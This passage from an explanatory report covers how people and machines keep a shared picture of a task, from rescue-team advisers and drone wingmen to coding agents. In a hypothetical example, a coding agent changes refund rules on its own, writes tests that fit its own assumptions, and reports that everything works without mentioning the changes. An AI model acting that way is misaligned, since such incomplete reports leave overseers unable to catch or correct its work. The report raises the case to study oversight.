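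For one of the advisers, scores were higher when a larger share of its messages gave information (r = 0.54) and lower when a larger share were motivational (r = −0.56). A rise in one share tends to lower the other, so the two findings are not independent. The adviser may also have encouraged teams that were already struggling. Bendell and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and each of its many correlations covers only the teams that worked with a single adviser.

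*A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the more basic objection that advisers in ASIST could handle their interactions with players, perhaps even optimally, without theory of mind. An adviser that reminded every team to look for markers before entering a room would not need to estimate what anyone knew. None of the experiment's eight conditions included such an adviser, so even the gains among weaker teams might have come from ordinary reminders. A better test would use a task in which teammates have different information and an adviser cannot do well without working out who knows what.

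Adam Fouse of Aptima told ASU News that AI's ability to supply the right information at the right time had been "a bit limited". A more recent system has done better. *Socratic* (2025) describes a software coach that watches two people work together and intervenes when their understanding of the task seems to have diverged. In a task called Flood, pairs with the coach averaged 6.1 points, compared with 5.3 for pairs without it (p < 0.01), even after a deduction for the time the interventions took. The coach intervened only 2.3 times on average. Its model of how teams behave had a success rate of just 58% on this task, so tracking can apparently be useful without being very accurate. But the pairs without the coach received no messages, so this experiment too leaves open whether simple reminders would have worked as well.

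Carnegie Mellon University describes research in which teams of four did an online search-and-rescue task. Live feedback on measures of collaboration, such as effort, did not improve their performance. One explanation is that people concentrate on whatever is being measured and neglect the rest of the task.

### Robots that keep a record of each teammate

The ASIST advisers could only send messages, but a robot can use the same kind of estimate to choose its own actions. In 2017 Matthias Scheutz, Scott DeLoach and Julie Adams proposed a framework for giving people and machines shared mental models. Robots that use it store what they have about each teammate as logical statements. For the rescuer in the corridor, the statements might be:

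- The rescuer's goal is to reach the casualty.
- The rescuer is walking down the corridor.
- The rescuer does not know that the corridor is blocked.

The robot can then follow one rule to warn any teammate whose route depends on something they don't know, and another to fetch a tool that a teammate will need next. Teammates don't have to ask for this help, and an engineer can read the statements afterwards to find out why the robot acted.

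Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, describe how Scheutz's group applied the framework to a simulated repair job on a space station. Two robots kept models of each other and of a human worker, and used them to coordinate. The group published work on these shared models in 2020, and in 2023 it combined them with proactivity, in which robots act before anyone asks. Both papers present the models as a way to improve how human-robot teams perform. However, two robots that share a record can also avoid duplicating each other's work, so any improvement in the team's results might not come from tracking the person. Kolb and colleagues point out that all earlier work with explicit records of this kind used simplified simulations, where it is much easier to find out what a person has seen.

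Their own system builds the record from a robot's camera. The robot follows a person around a house while its software keeps two maps of where objects are, one for the robot and one for what the person probably believes:

1. The software detects objects in the camera image and updates the robot's map.
2. When the person is in view, it estimates which way they are facing from the position of their hips and shoulders.
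3. It finds the objects on the robot's map that are in the person's field of view with no wall in between, and copies their positions to the person's map.
4. If the robot loses sight of the person for a while, the software works out a likely route between the two sightings and adds what the person would have seen on the way.

In the rescuer's case, the fallen ceiling would be on the robot's map but not on hers, because a wall separated her from the corridor when the ceiling fell.

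Kolb and colleagues tested this in a simulated house. A person leaves it tidy, somebody moves most of the objects, and the person comes back and walks through the rooms. The software estimated where the person believed each object to be, and was off by about 0.36 metres on average. Some of this error came from the simulator, since the error was nearly 0.25 metres even when nothing had moved.

The test favoured the method because the simulated person noticed everything in view, whereas real people often look at something without taking it in. The crew of the Vincennes had the airliner's altitude on a display, so software that counts everything displayed as known might have recorded that they knew it was climbing. The method also covers only perception, the first level of situation awareness. It can estimate whether the rescuer has seen the rubble, but not whether she realises that the rubble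 blocks her way out.

Kolb and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot but did not measure how accurately it inferred a real person's beliefs. They note that nobody has yet collected people's answers to questions about situation awareness in a realistic home or workplace. Researchers could use freeze probes to collect these answers and compare them with the beliefs the robot inferred.

### What language models infer about collaborators

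People also reveal what they know in conversation, where language models might help. In *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded 25 pairs of people doing the Map Task, a standard exercise in communication research. One person, the guide, has a map with a route on it. The other, the follower, has a map showing only the landmarks and tries to draw the route from typed messages.

Participants paused three times to say what they were thinking. Afterwards they reviewed each action and chose labels for how well they had understood the team's goal, what they had thought their partner intended, and why they had acted. This produced 2,987 labelled actions. Chen and colleagues then had six language models predict the labels for a person's next action.

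The table shows results for GPT-5.5 and for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model trained on part of the data. Ranges cover both pairs in which the guide could see the follower's drawing and pairs in which it was hidden. The last column shows roughly how often a program would be right by always choosing the most common label.

| Label | GPT-5.5, guides | GPT-5.5, followers | Trained Qwen3-4B, followers | Most common label, both roles |
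|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team's goal | 35–41% | 68–72% | 81–88% | 57% |
| Partner's intent | 36–37% | 70–75% | 84% | 65% |
| Own reasoning | 29–32% | 59–60% | 65–70% | 42% |

GPT-5.5 did only moderately better than this simple strategy for followers, and apparently worse for guides. Followers may be easier because much of their thinking responds to the guide's last message, whereas guides plan the route and check on their partner without saying so. The comparison is approximate because the last column combines both roles. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may do better.

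Other features of the test make it hard to apply to a working assistant. The models received the labels that participants had given their earlier actions, which an assistant would not normally have. The labels are also broad, so "clear on what to do" can describe a follower who confidently draws a line past the wrong landmark. The dataset therefore doesn't show whether a model would notice that a rescuer has a false belief about a corridor.

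Even giving GPT-5.5 the follower's actual label raised its accuracy in predicting the type of the next action only slightly, from 56% to 58% in pairs where the guide could see the drawing and from 59% to 61% in the others.

A shared view did not improve the drawings either. When the guide could watch the follower draw, pairs reported closer agreement about what they were doing, but their average accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.67 for the other pairs.

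### Errors, interruptions and surveillance

Software that tracks what people know can make two kinds of mistake. If it wrongly records that a rescuer knows about a blocked corridor, it doesn't warn her and she walks into a dead end. It can also miss that she already knows, and interrupt her with a warning she doesn't need.

Suppose the dead end would delay her by 60 seconds and listening to a warning takes 5. A warning then saves time on average if the chance that she doesn't know is above 5/60, or about 8%. If the warning would interrupt an important radio call and delay her by 30 seconds, the chance has to be above 50%. The software therefore needs to estimate how busy she is as well as what she knows.

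Kolb and colleagues' results show how hard it is to avoid both missed warnings and useless ones. They gave a language model the objects a person was wrong about and had it decide which ones mattered for an activity, such as cooking a meal. When the model considered all the objects together, it found 86% of the relevant ones, but only 56% of its warnings were relevant. When it considered one object at a time, 77% of its warnings were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant objects. Kolb and colleagues prefer the one-at-a-time method because they expect people to mind wrong advice more than missing advice. This seems right for a kitchen, but in a collapsing building a missed warning could be far worse than an unnecessary one.

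Tracking also requires watching people closely. Pynadath and colleagues' adviser used profiles of players' anxiety and anger, a measure of how much they trusted their teammates, and an estimate, based partly on audio recordings, of who was leading. An employer could use such records to judge staff, and people who expect that may become less willing to admit the confusion that the software needs to detect.

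All six ASIST advisers had access to players' profiles, so Bendell and colleagues could not tell whether this personal data improved the advice. To estimate whether a rescuer knows about a blocked corridor, software mainly needs her position, the direction she is facing and the messages she has received. Kolb and colleagues' system works without wearable sensors, and they chose a language model small enough to run locally, partly for privacy.

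If people were trained to show what they know, machines would have to infer less of it. The markers in ASIST showed both teammates and software what players knew, as long as players removed outdated markers. A rescuer trained to repeat each warning aloud gives better evidence that she has understood it than a camera can get from the direction her shoulders face.

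## Fighter pilots and drone wingmen

A fighter pilot in combat has a few seconds to give a drone each order, whereas a rescuer may have time to repeat a warning aloud for a robot. The drone has to act on whatever the order contains. The US Air Force is building teams of pilots and drones in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. The drones are jets that cost roughly a third as much as a crewed fighter and will fly alongside one, for example to carry extra missiles or jam enemy radar.

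In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two designs into production, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril. Prototypes of both have since fired a missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). The Air Force wants at least 500 of the drones by 2032, but none is in operational service yet.

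Each drone has two layers of software. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft safely in the air, and mission autonomy chooses the manoeuvres and tactics. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* explains that a standard interface joins the two, so engineers can replace the mission software without changing the flight software. In one test flight, a Fury drone switched from one company's mission software to another's without landing. *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* (Seck, 2026) reports that three companies won contracts in June to develop this software further. A pilot might therefore fly with two identical-looking drones that respond differently to the same order.

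### What an order leaves out

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a Fury drone in flight for the first time. The pilot sent "high-level tactical directives" to a single drone, according to an Air Force release quoted in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the drone's software interpreted the directives and carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

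The Air Force did not list the directives, but earlier trials with an older drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, suggest what they may include. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reports that an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 in October 2025. BoltFlight's *U.S. Air Force Demonstrates F-22 and MQ-20 Avenger Manned-Unmanned Teaming* reports that the commands in a later trial included flying to set points, patrolling an area and engaging an airborne threat.

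A pilot might order a patrol by tapping a point on the map. The order specifies a place and a purpose, but the software still needs a height, a speed, a pattern of turns and a rule for when to switch on the radar. Radar can detect distant aircraft, but it also reveals the drone's position. The more important gaps are how far the drone may chase an intruder and whether it should keep patrolling if the aircraft it was protecting have gone home. Designers can fill some of these gaps with default rules, and planners can fill others before take-off. The software has to resolve the rest in flight.

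The drone's software is given its goal explicitly but has to fill in the limits and priorities, whereas the software of the joystick-controlled robot arm had to infer which object its user wanted. A mistake about limits or priorities can stay hidden for a long time. A drone that must guard an area and a drone that must hunt intruders will fly the same circles until an unknown aircraft appears 60 miles away. The hunting drone will then leave, and a pilot who was counting on a guard will have a gap in the defences. The word "ready" hid a similar difference between the Patriot director's intention and his system's settings before the F-18 shootdown.

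The drone could fill the gaps in the pilot's order and send it back, for example as "patrol, chase limit 20 miles, radar off", so that the pilot can correct it. Checking each order takes some of the pilot's attention. If the defaults are few and stable, pilots could learn them on the ground and check only the exceptions.

### How the crews are preparing

The Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, which the Air Force raised to squadron level in June 2025, does most of the preparation. In simulators, the unit tries out ways to use the drones, then flies them to check the results, according to *Experimental Operations Unit activated, accelerating Collaborative Combat Aircraft integration* (Abordo, 2025). It is also writing a "playbook" of tactics for future pilots.

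In April 2026 the unit ran a series of Fury flights in California without relying on engineers or test pilots to control the aircraft. Its members used a laptop to load mission plans, start the take-off and send new orders during the flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* adds that a handful of maintainers needed only a few days of training. The short training is encouraging for maintenance, but the laptop operators were on the ground and did not have to fly a fighter at the same time, as a pilot directing a drone wingman would.

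The tests became harder in the autumn. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November, drones running the Hivemind mission software flew in formation and carried out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. At the start of December, two Vengeances and two Furies flew from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the experimental unit's director of operations, as calling the exercise a first dip of the toe. He hopes that it will build trust as well as answer technical questions, such as whether the button for "target" works.

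Little else about the training is public. As of early December 2026, the Air Force has not published a syllabus for pilots who direct these drones, a required number of practice hours or any simulator scores. It would not discuss its plans for Emerald Flag with DefenseScoop and promised only "limited details" afterwards. General Atomics declined to say what it had learned from its missile test.

Even the outline of a course seems unsettled. In *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*, Cantwell (2026) reports that the experimental unit's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, described early work on which jobs existing specialists could do and which might need new training. An interview published by IQPC, a conference organiser, suggests that pilots should learn to direct drones late in their education, when they learn to lead formations and plan missions. That makes sense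 if directing drones is mostly about command, but pilots would then have less time to learn how the software behaves.

### How many drones one pilot can direct

On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, told a training conference that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". He said operators already had more to think about than they could handle. He thought deciding where to point and what to shoot had to become largely intuitive, like using a phone, however complex the underlying system. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) gives his remarks at length.

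Nearly two years earlier, Major General Joseph Kunkel, who worked on the design of the future force, sounded much more confident. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* quotes him as saying that fairly simple autonomy had already reduced pilots' workload enough for them to use the drones very effectively. Neither general gave any measurements, but both may be right, because better autonomy reduces the work of giving orders while every extra sensor adds information that someone has to interpret.

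Proposals for the number of drones per crewed fighter have ranged from three to eight, and Trevithick writes that the Air Force's current expectation is unclear. For illustration, if flying and fighting in the pilot's own jet takes 36 seconds of attention per minute, 24 seconds remain for the drones. That allows 8 seconds per drone with three drones, but only 3 seconds with eight. Going from three to eight would therefore require designers to cut the attention each drone needs by more than half.

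Averages like these are also optimistic, because demands on the pilot do not arrive evenly. Eight drones on a quiet patrol may need almost nothing from the pilot, but if enemy fighters appear, several may need a decision at once while the pilot's own aircraft is in danger. A test should therefore count how many drones a pilot can direct during the worst minute of a mission.

In 2023 General Mark Kelly, then head of Air Combat Command, recommended that pilots learn to work with one drone before controlling more, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The October flight followed that advice. NAVAIR, the US Navy's aircraft command, describes F-35 pilots in simulators using touchscreen tablets to direct several drones while fighting complex threats. The same simulators could be used to find out safely how many drones a pilot can direct, by adding drones until pilots start to miss things.

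### Showing the plan, the reasons and the forecast

If pilots cannot take in everything a drone records, designers have to choose what to show. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a way to choose, called agent transparency. Its three levels follow Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

At the first level, the machine shows its current goal, status and plan. A drone's display might read "patrolling, turning east, half fuel". The second level adds its reasons, such as "turning east because of an unknown aircraft". The third adds its projections and how uncertain they are, such as "interception in three minutes, probably hostile, too little fuel to resume the patrol afterwards". A pilot who saw only the first level would know that the drone was leaving, but would need the third to learn that it wouldn't return to its patrol, in time to send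 a replacement.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues compared three versions of a computer display for directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, software recommended a first-choice plan and a second choice. One version showed basic information about the plans, another added the software's reasons, and the last also included projected outcomes and uncertainty. Each participant completed eight missions with each version.

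The software's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because the participant had information that the software lacked, such as a change in what the commander wanted. As the display showed more information, participants became better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones, and they trusted the software more. Their workload did not rise, and they did not take longer to decide. Unlike the drone crews who received calibration training, these participants could choose another plan, so their decisions are fairly direct evidence of whether they relied on the software at the right times.

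The experiment suggests that extra information does not have to overwhelm people if it bears on a decision they are already making. Seeing the software's reasons would have helped participants spot which fact it had missed. But they sat at a computer and considered one recommendation at a time, without having to fly an aircraft. The software was also wrong so often that they had good reason to check it. If a drone made only one mistake in a hundred orders, pilots might stop reading its reasons.

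Pilots can learn some of the reasons for a drone's actions after landing. Fighter pilots review each flight together in a debrief, and Jensen wants them to do the same with the drones. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he would like to ask a language model what the software did at a given moment and why. This would give pilots less to read in the air and help them predict the drone's behaviour on later flights. The tool is still in development, and a language model can produce a plausible reason that was not the real one. Pilots who learned from such explanations would be very confident in a wrong mental model of the drone. The tool should therefore tie each explanation to the recorded data and calculations behind the manoeuvre.

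### Robots that use soldiers' map symbols

Army researchers have tried to make orders easier for soldiers and robots to share. Soldiers already plan with standard map symbols, such as the phase line, which is drawn across an area to help units coordinate when and where they move. An expert programmer usually has to translate a plan sketched in these symbols into instructions for robots, which can take from minutes to hours. In *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*, Aldridge, Errico and colleagues describe PETAAR, a set of tools meant to turn the sketch directly into a plan the robots can carry out, so that soldiers, commanders and robots all work from the same drawing.

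In a 2025 pilot study at West Point, 22 people moved four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation, stopping at three phase lines to radio for permission to continue. Everyone did this twice, once by placing a separate destination for each robot at each line, and once by using an Army mapping program to place one destination per line for the whole group. With the program, the robots kept the formation themselves. Every 30 seconds, a researcher asked a yes-or-no question about the situation.

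| Average result | Separate destinations | One destination for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the situation | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Formation score (out of 12) | 9.45 | 12 |
| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| Time to finish | 4.05 min | 4.32 min |

The differences in correct answers (p = 0.02) and formation scores were statistically significant, while those in workload and time were not. The formation score was perfect because the robots kept formation automatically. Situation awareness improved by about one correct answer in twenty, on simple questions such as whether the team had five robots.

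These results provide little evidence about the effect of the symbols. The two conditions differed in the program people used for planning and in how much the robots did for themselves, and either difference could explain the better answers. Everyone also received the same mission sketch, with the phase lines drawn on it, and used the same program to watch the robots move. The most likely explanation is that placing three destinations instead of twelve left people more time to look around. A test of the symbols would give one group the familiar symbols and another an unfamiliar set, while keeping the robots' abilities the same.

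Using familiar military symbols to command robots is still attractive because soldiers would have less to learn, but it can lead them to expect too much of the robot. A sergeant who halts at a phase line will probably also look for cover and watch the far side, while a robot may simply stop in the open. The symbol marks where to halt but leaves out much of what soldiers have learned to do there. Drones that took orders in pilots' own vocabulary would raise the same problem, so training would have to cover where the machine's meaning of a word differs from the pilot's.

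### What a display can show and what pilots have to learn

A display is the best source for information that changes during the flight, such as a drone's position, fuel and current order. Pilots have to learn other things beforehand, including how the software usually fills gaps in an order and which situations cause it to make errors. A display cannot reliably supply this knowledge, because software that has misinterpreted its sensor data will show the error as fact, perhaps with a low figure for uncertainty.

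Frequent software changes make this knowledge harder to keep up to date. According to Cantwell, Jensen wants his unit to fly, criticise what the drone did, send in the fixes and have improved software the next day. In effect, the pilots and the drone would train together. But if an update changes how far a drone will chase an intruder, pilots need to hear about it in the briefing and preferably try it in a simulator. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the service expects to learn over time how such changes should affect pilot training.

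Practice also seems to change what pilots want to see. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's purchases of fighters, said that pilots new to the drones asked for every bit of information and wanted to control every detail. Seck quotes him as saying that as they grew more comfortable, their attitude became "Nah, I don't need to see that." Cantwell adds that repetition in simulators was especially helpful.

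Helfrich presents this as progress, and it may be. Experienced pilots may have learned which few items matter, in which case training can partly substitute for a better display. But they may instead have stopped checking because nothing had gone wrong yet. The Air Force could test this by giving experienced pilots a simulated mission in which a drone misinterprets an order, with half using the reduced display they prefer and half using the full one. If those with the reduced display noticed the mistake just as quickly, it would be safe to leave the other items off the screen.

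## People who direct software agents

A pilot can check on a drone during a flight, but someone who gives a software agent a task may not check on it for hours. These agents are language models connected to tools. They can search files, write and run programs, and use the results to choose the next step. Programmers already give them whole tasks, and researchers have begun to study how a person and an agent keep their understanding of the work compatible.

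### How a developer shares a goal with an agent

Suppose a developer at a theatre asks a software agent, in one sentence, to let customers cancel tickets on the theatre's website. The agent also loads an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, where she and her colleagues keep rules for the whole project, such as which tests to run. The agent asks how late a customer may cancel, and she answers 24 hours before the performance. At nine o'clock she approves its written plan and turns to other work. At noon the agent reports that cancellation works and that every test passes.

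In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects, then asked them to diagram how they supervised the work. In the classic account of supervisory control, a person makes a plan and then translates it into commands. With coding agents, these two steps often merge because the agent can act on the plan as written, and one developer said that "the planning itself was the teaching".

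Developers therefore work hard on the plan. Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit discussions from the summer of 2026. Some developers had the agent interview them about missing details, or had a second model criticise the draft. Others listed the files the agent could change and what it must leave alone. Such lists set in advance the kind of limits that a pilot's order to a drone leaves open.

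Many developers don't watch an agent while it works. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found that they rarely followed an agent's work as it happened. The developers gave agents small tasks and checked the results afterwards. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and agents could do less then than they can now. But Park and colleagues' participants also described waiting as a separate stage. Some used the time to direct other agents, and one watched YouTube.

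### How the two pictures drift apart

At ten o'clock, the theatre's agent finds that tickets bought with gift vouchers have no bank card to refund. The plan doesn't cover this, so the agent makes those tickets non-refundable. At eleven, the developer's manager changes the cancellation deadline to 48 hours. The developer writes this in her meeting notes, which the agent doesn't have. By noon, the developer and the agent each have a different understanding of the task from the one in the plan and from each other's, and the progress report mentions neither change. The tests pass because the agent wrote them for bank cards and a 24-hour deadline.

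*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) describes shared understanding as a cycle in which teams build a shared basis for action, act on it, diverge in their understanding and rebuild it. The study covered a scientific team, a machine-learning team and the researchers' own group at Microsoft Research, which kept its goals, specifications and meeting transcripts where both people and agents could use them. The group's thinking often changed while its written goals stayed the same. Some of the newer thinking was in the transcripts, but there were 186 of them, and the agents consulted the goals and specifications first.

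So giving the theatre's agent the meeting notes might not have been enough. The agent would also have needed to treat the new deadline as replacing the one in the plan. Lindley and colleagues argue that people and agents need to know a record's content and its status, including whether it is still current and who accepts it.

They suggest checking this at "consequential moments", when an action depends on a record that may be out of date and a mistake would spread or be hard to undo. At the theatre, the agent could stop before the new code can move real money and ask whether 24 hours is still right and what should happen to voucher tickets. The advice is sensible, but it comes from small qualitative studies, one of them about the researchers' own work, and nobody has tested whether following it prevents mistakes.

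If nobody checks earlier, the developer has to find the differences when she reviews the finished work. One of Park and colleagues' participants said that a plan can't capture everything they intend, and that the agent's guesses become visible only at review. Reviewers may miss them even then. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that reviewers often assumed the agent had done what its plan described, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. At the theatre, a developer who made these assumptions would miss both mistakes. A more useful progress report would list every assumption the agent had made and every departure from the plan, beginning with the voucher tickets.

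Corrections can cause further drift. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review everything again after each fix, because the agent might have changed other parts too. One developer wrote on Reddit that in a long session an agent "starts building on its own previous assumptions". Lou and colleagues argue that repeated updating can widen a divergence instead of correcting it. When redirecting an agent fails, it may be better to correct the plan and start again, as one of the interviewed developers did.

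### What instruction files add

Standing instruction files, which are meant to keep an agent on course, have done little for its success rate. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written such files. The success rate rose by 2.4% on average with the developers' files, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Files that the models wrote themselves brought no improvement and raised running costs by 20 to 23%. The agents followed the instructions, and often explored and tested more as a result.

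Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found much the same in 288 runs with two agents. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without a context file and 55.6% with the whole file in its instructions, while Codex solved 58.8% without and 56.9% with. After examining the near misses, Khatri concluded that the problem was mostly the agents' lack of skill in building the solution, not missing facts about the project. The experiment was small, with at most 17 tasks per agent, so even an improvement of 30 percentage points had only a 57% chance of being statistically significant.

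Both experiments gave the agent a description of the task and scored its code with tests, which left less unstated intent for a file to supply, so neither tested what the theatre needs. A file is more useful for local rules, such as never connecting new code to real payments without approval. A possible example comes from Khatri's results, where one project's file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per run on average, compared with 3.7 without it, and finished in nearly a quarter less time. That comparison covers only a few tasks, and Khatri treats it as exploratory.

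Agents tend to follow these files, so an outdated rule can do harm. If the developer had put the 24-hour deadline in the theatre's file, the agent might have kept applying it to every later task.

### Learning where an AI makes mistakes

A developer can't check everything an agent produces with equal care, so it helps to know where mistakes are likely. In calibration training, drone crews were told that their AI pilot was prone to errors. Learning an AI's *error boundary* is more specific, because it means learning which cases the AI gets right and which it gets wrong.

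In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this with a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin gave a recommendation for each object. Accepting the recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could instead have the correct answer computed for them, but they earned nothing for it.

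Marvin's recommendations were right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted them would earn an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object. But its mistakes followed a pattern. For example, it might be wrong about every blue square and right about everything else. A player who worked out the pattern could accept only the correct recommendations and earn $3.20 per 100 objects. The objects' true labels were random, so players could improve only by learning when to trust Marvin.

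### An onboarding experiment from 2023

Players of Bansal and colleagues' game had to find the pattern by trial and error. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) developed software that finds such patterns and turns them into lessons. In their main experiment, people decided whether blurred photographs of roads contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition program.

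First, 25 people did the task with and without the program's help. This showed when people were right, when the program was right and when people chose to use its answer. The software then prepared the lessons:

1. It represented each photograph as a list of numbers, so that similar scenes had similar numbers.
2. It searched for groups of similar photographs, called regions, in which people lost the most by relying on the program too much or too little.
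3. A language model described each region in words, using captions of photographs inside and outside it.
4. The software looked for photographs that fitted the description but lay outside the region, and for photographs inside it that fitted badly. The language model used these to revise the description.

The value of a region is the number of mistakes that a better rule would prevent. Suppose a region contains 100 photographs of highways at night. People working alone are right about 60 of them, and the program is right about 85. If people usually ignore the program there, a rule to use its answer would prevent about 25 mistakes. The revision in step 4 matters because captions rarely mention what is missing. In one example, the first description covered highways at night in any weather. The language model added that the roads had little traffic only after comparing the region with busy streets.

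In each lesson, the trainee judged a photograph from one region and learned whether their answer and the program's were right. The trainee then saw the region's description, more photographs from it, how often people and the program were right there, and advice to use or ignore the program's answer. Trainees repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues also tried the method on multiple-choice questions, with answers from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. About 50 people took part in each version of the training.

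| Average accuracy | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, advice on each item but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons significantly improved accuracy on traffic lights (p = 0.042) but made no difference on the questions. Mozannar and colleagues give two likely reasons. GPT-3.5 was far better at the questions than people were, so there were probably fewer cases where people would do better to ignore it. Each of its answers also came with a one-sentence explanation that often showed uncertainty, so people already had a clue about when to doubt it.

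On traffic lights, people and the program were about equally accurate, so there was more to gain from knowing which to trust in a given scene. It is less clear that the new way of finding regions made the difference. Simpler lessons, based on regions from an older method, led to 80.4% accuracy, which was not significantly better than having no lessons. But the 2.2-point gap between the two kinds of lesson could also be due to chance.

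The evidence from newer systems is mixed. The AI course for doctors in Pakistan did not fully protect them from ChatGPT's errors, while early guidance helped players of the logistics game use their AI partner. This may be partly because the players learned about the partner they were about to use, while the doctors' course covered AI in general.

### When an update changes the mistakes

What people learn about an AI's mistakes can become wrong when the AI is updated. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will return to hospital. It is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions about these patients because she still trusts the software's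 predictions for them.

In the Marvin game, an update that makes Marvin more accurate can cut a player's earnings from $3.20 to 20 cents. Suppose the update raises Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%, but its 15 mistakes per 100 objects are now all on objects other than blue squares. A player who still distrusts only blue squares accepts 80 recommendations, of which 65 are right and 15 wrong, and earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. If the update had only removed mistakes on blue squares, the player would have kept earning $3.20 and could have learned to earn more.

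Bansal and colleagues tested this by updating Marvin halfway through a game of 150 objects. Scores rose when the update introduced no new kinds of mistake. When it introduced new ones, players scored lower than those whose Marvin had never improved, because they had to relearn the pattern of its mistakes.

The developer can reduce the problem. Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In one of their tests, on software that predicts deaths in hospital, compatibility was only 40% even though the new version was more accurate overall. Their remedy changes what the software learns to minimise:

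new loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ penalizes new mistakes more heavily in training. Up to a point, this made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility could reduce accuracy.

Compatibility is harder to measure for a coding agent because its tasks vary so much. A team could rerun a set of old tasks after each update and tell its developers which ones now fail. The same check would be useful before switching to another company's agent. Of the 15 tasks that both of Khatri's agents attempted, six were borderline for only one agent, meaning that it solved the task on some attempts and failed on others. A developer's sense of which tasks are risky may therefore carry over only partly from one agent to another.

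### Rewarding a model for asking

Clarifying questions can correct a misunderstanding before it causes damage, but language models have tended to ask too few. Lindley and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which models did less than people to check that both sides in a conversation understood each other, and seemed to assume that they did.

The way training rewards a model can encourage this. If people or software score one reply at a time, finished code will often look better than a question. If the score depends on how the whole conversation turns out, a question can be worth the delay. Suppose the theatre's agent could guess the cancellation deadline correctly 60% of the time, and a wrong guess would give the developer 30 minutes of rework. Guessing would then take up 12 minutes of her time on average, while answering a question would take 2. If the agent could guess correctly 95% of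 the time, the average would fall to 1.5 minutes, and it should go ahead without asking.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a Minecraft assistant with a reward based on the outcome of the whole task. The assistant responded to corrections but did not ask questions in words, so the result shows only that this kind of reward can teach a model to infer a goal. A chat model would also need realistic practice partners. If it trained with simulated users who always knew exactly what they wanted, it might learn to ask questions that real people can't answer.

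People can also get an agent to ask more questions without retraining the model. The scientific team that Lindley and colleagues studied used "question loops", in which the agent asked about the planned analysis one question at a time before writing any code. The team often answered together. Three people gave three different answers to one question, which exposed a disagreement that would have stayed hidden if the agent had guessed better.

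### A false picture in cybersecurity tests

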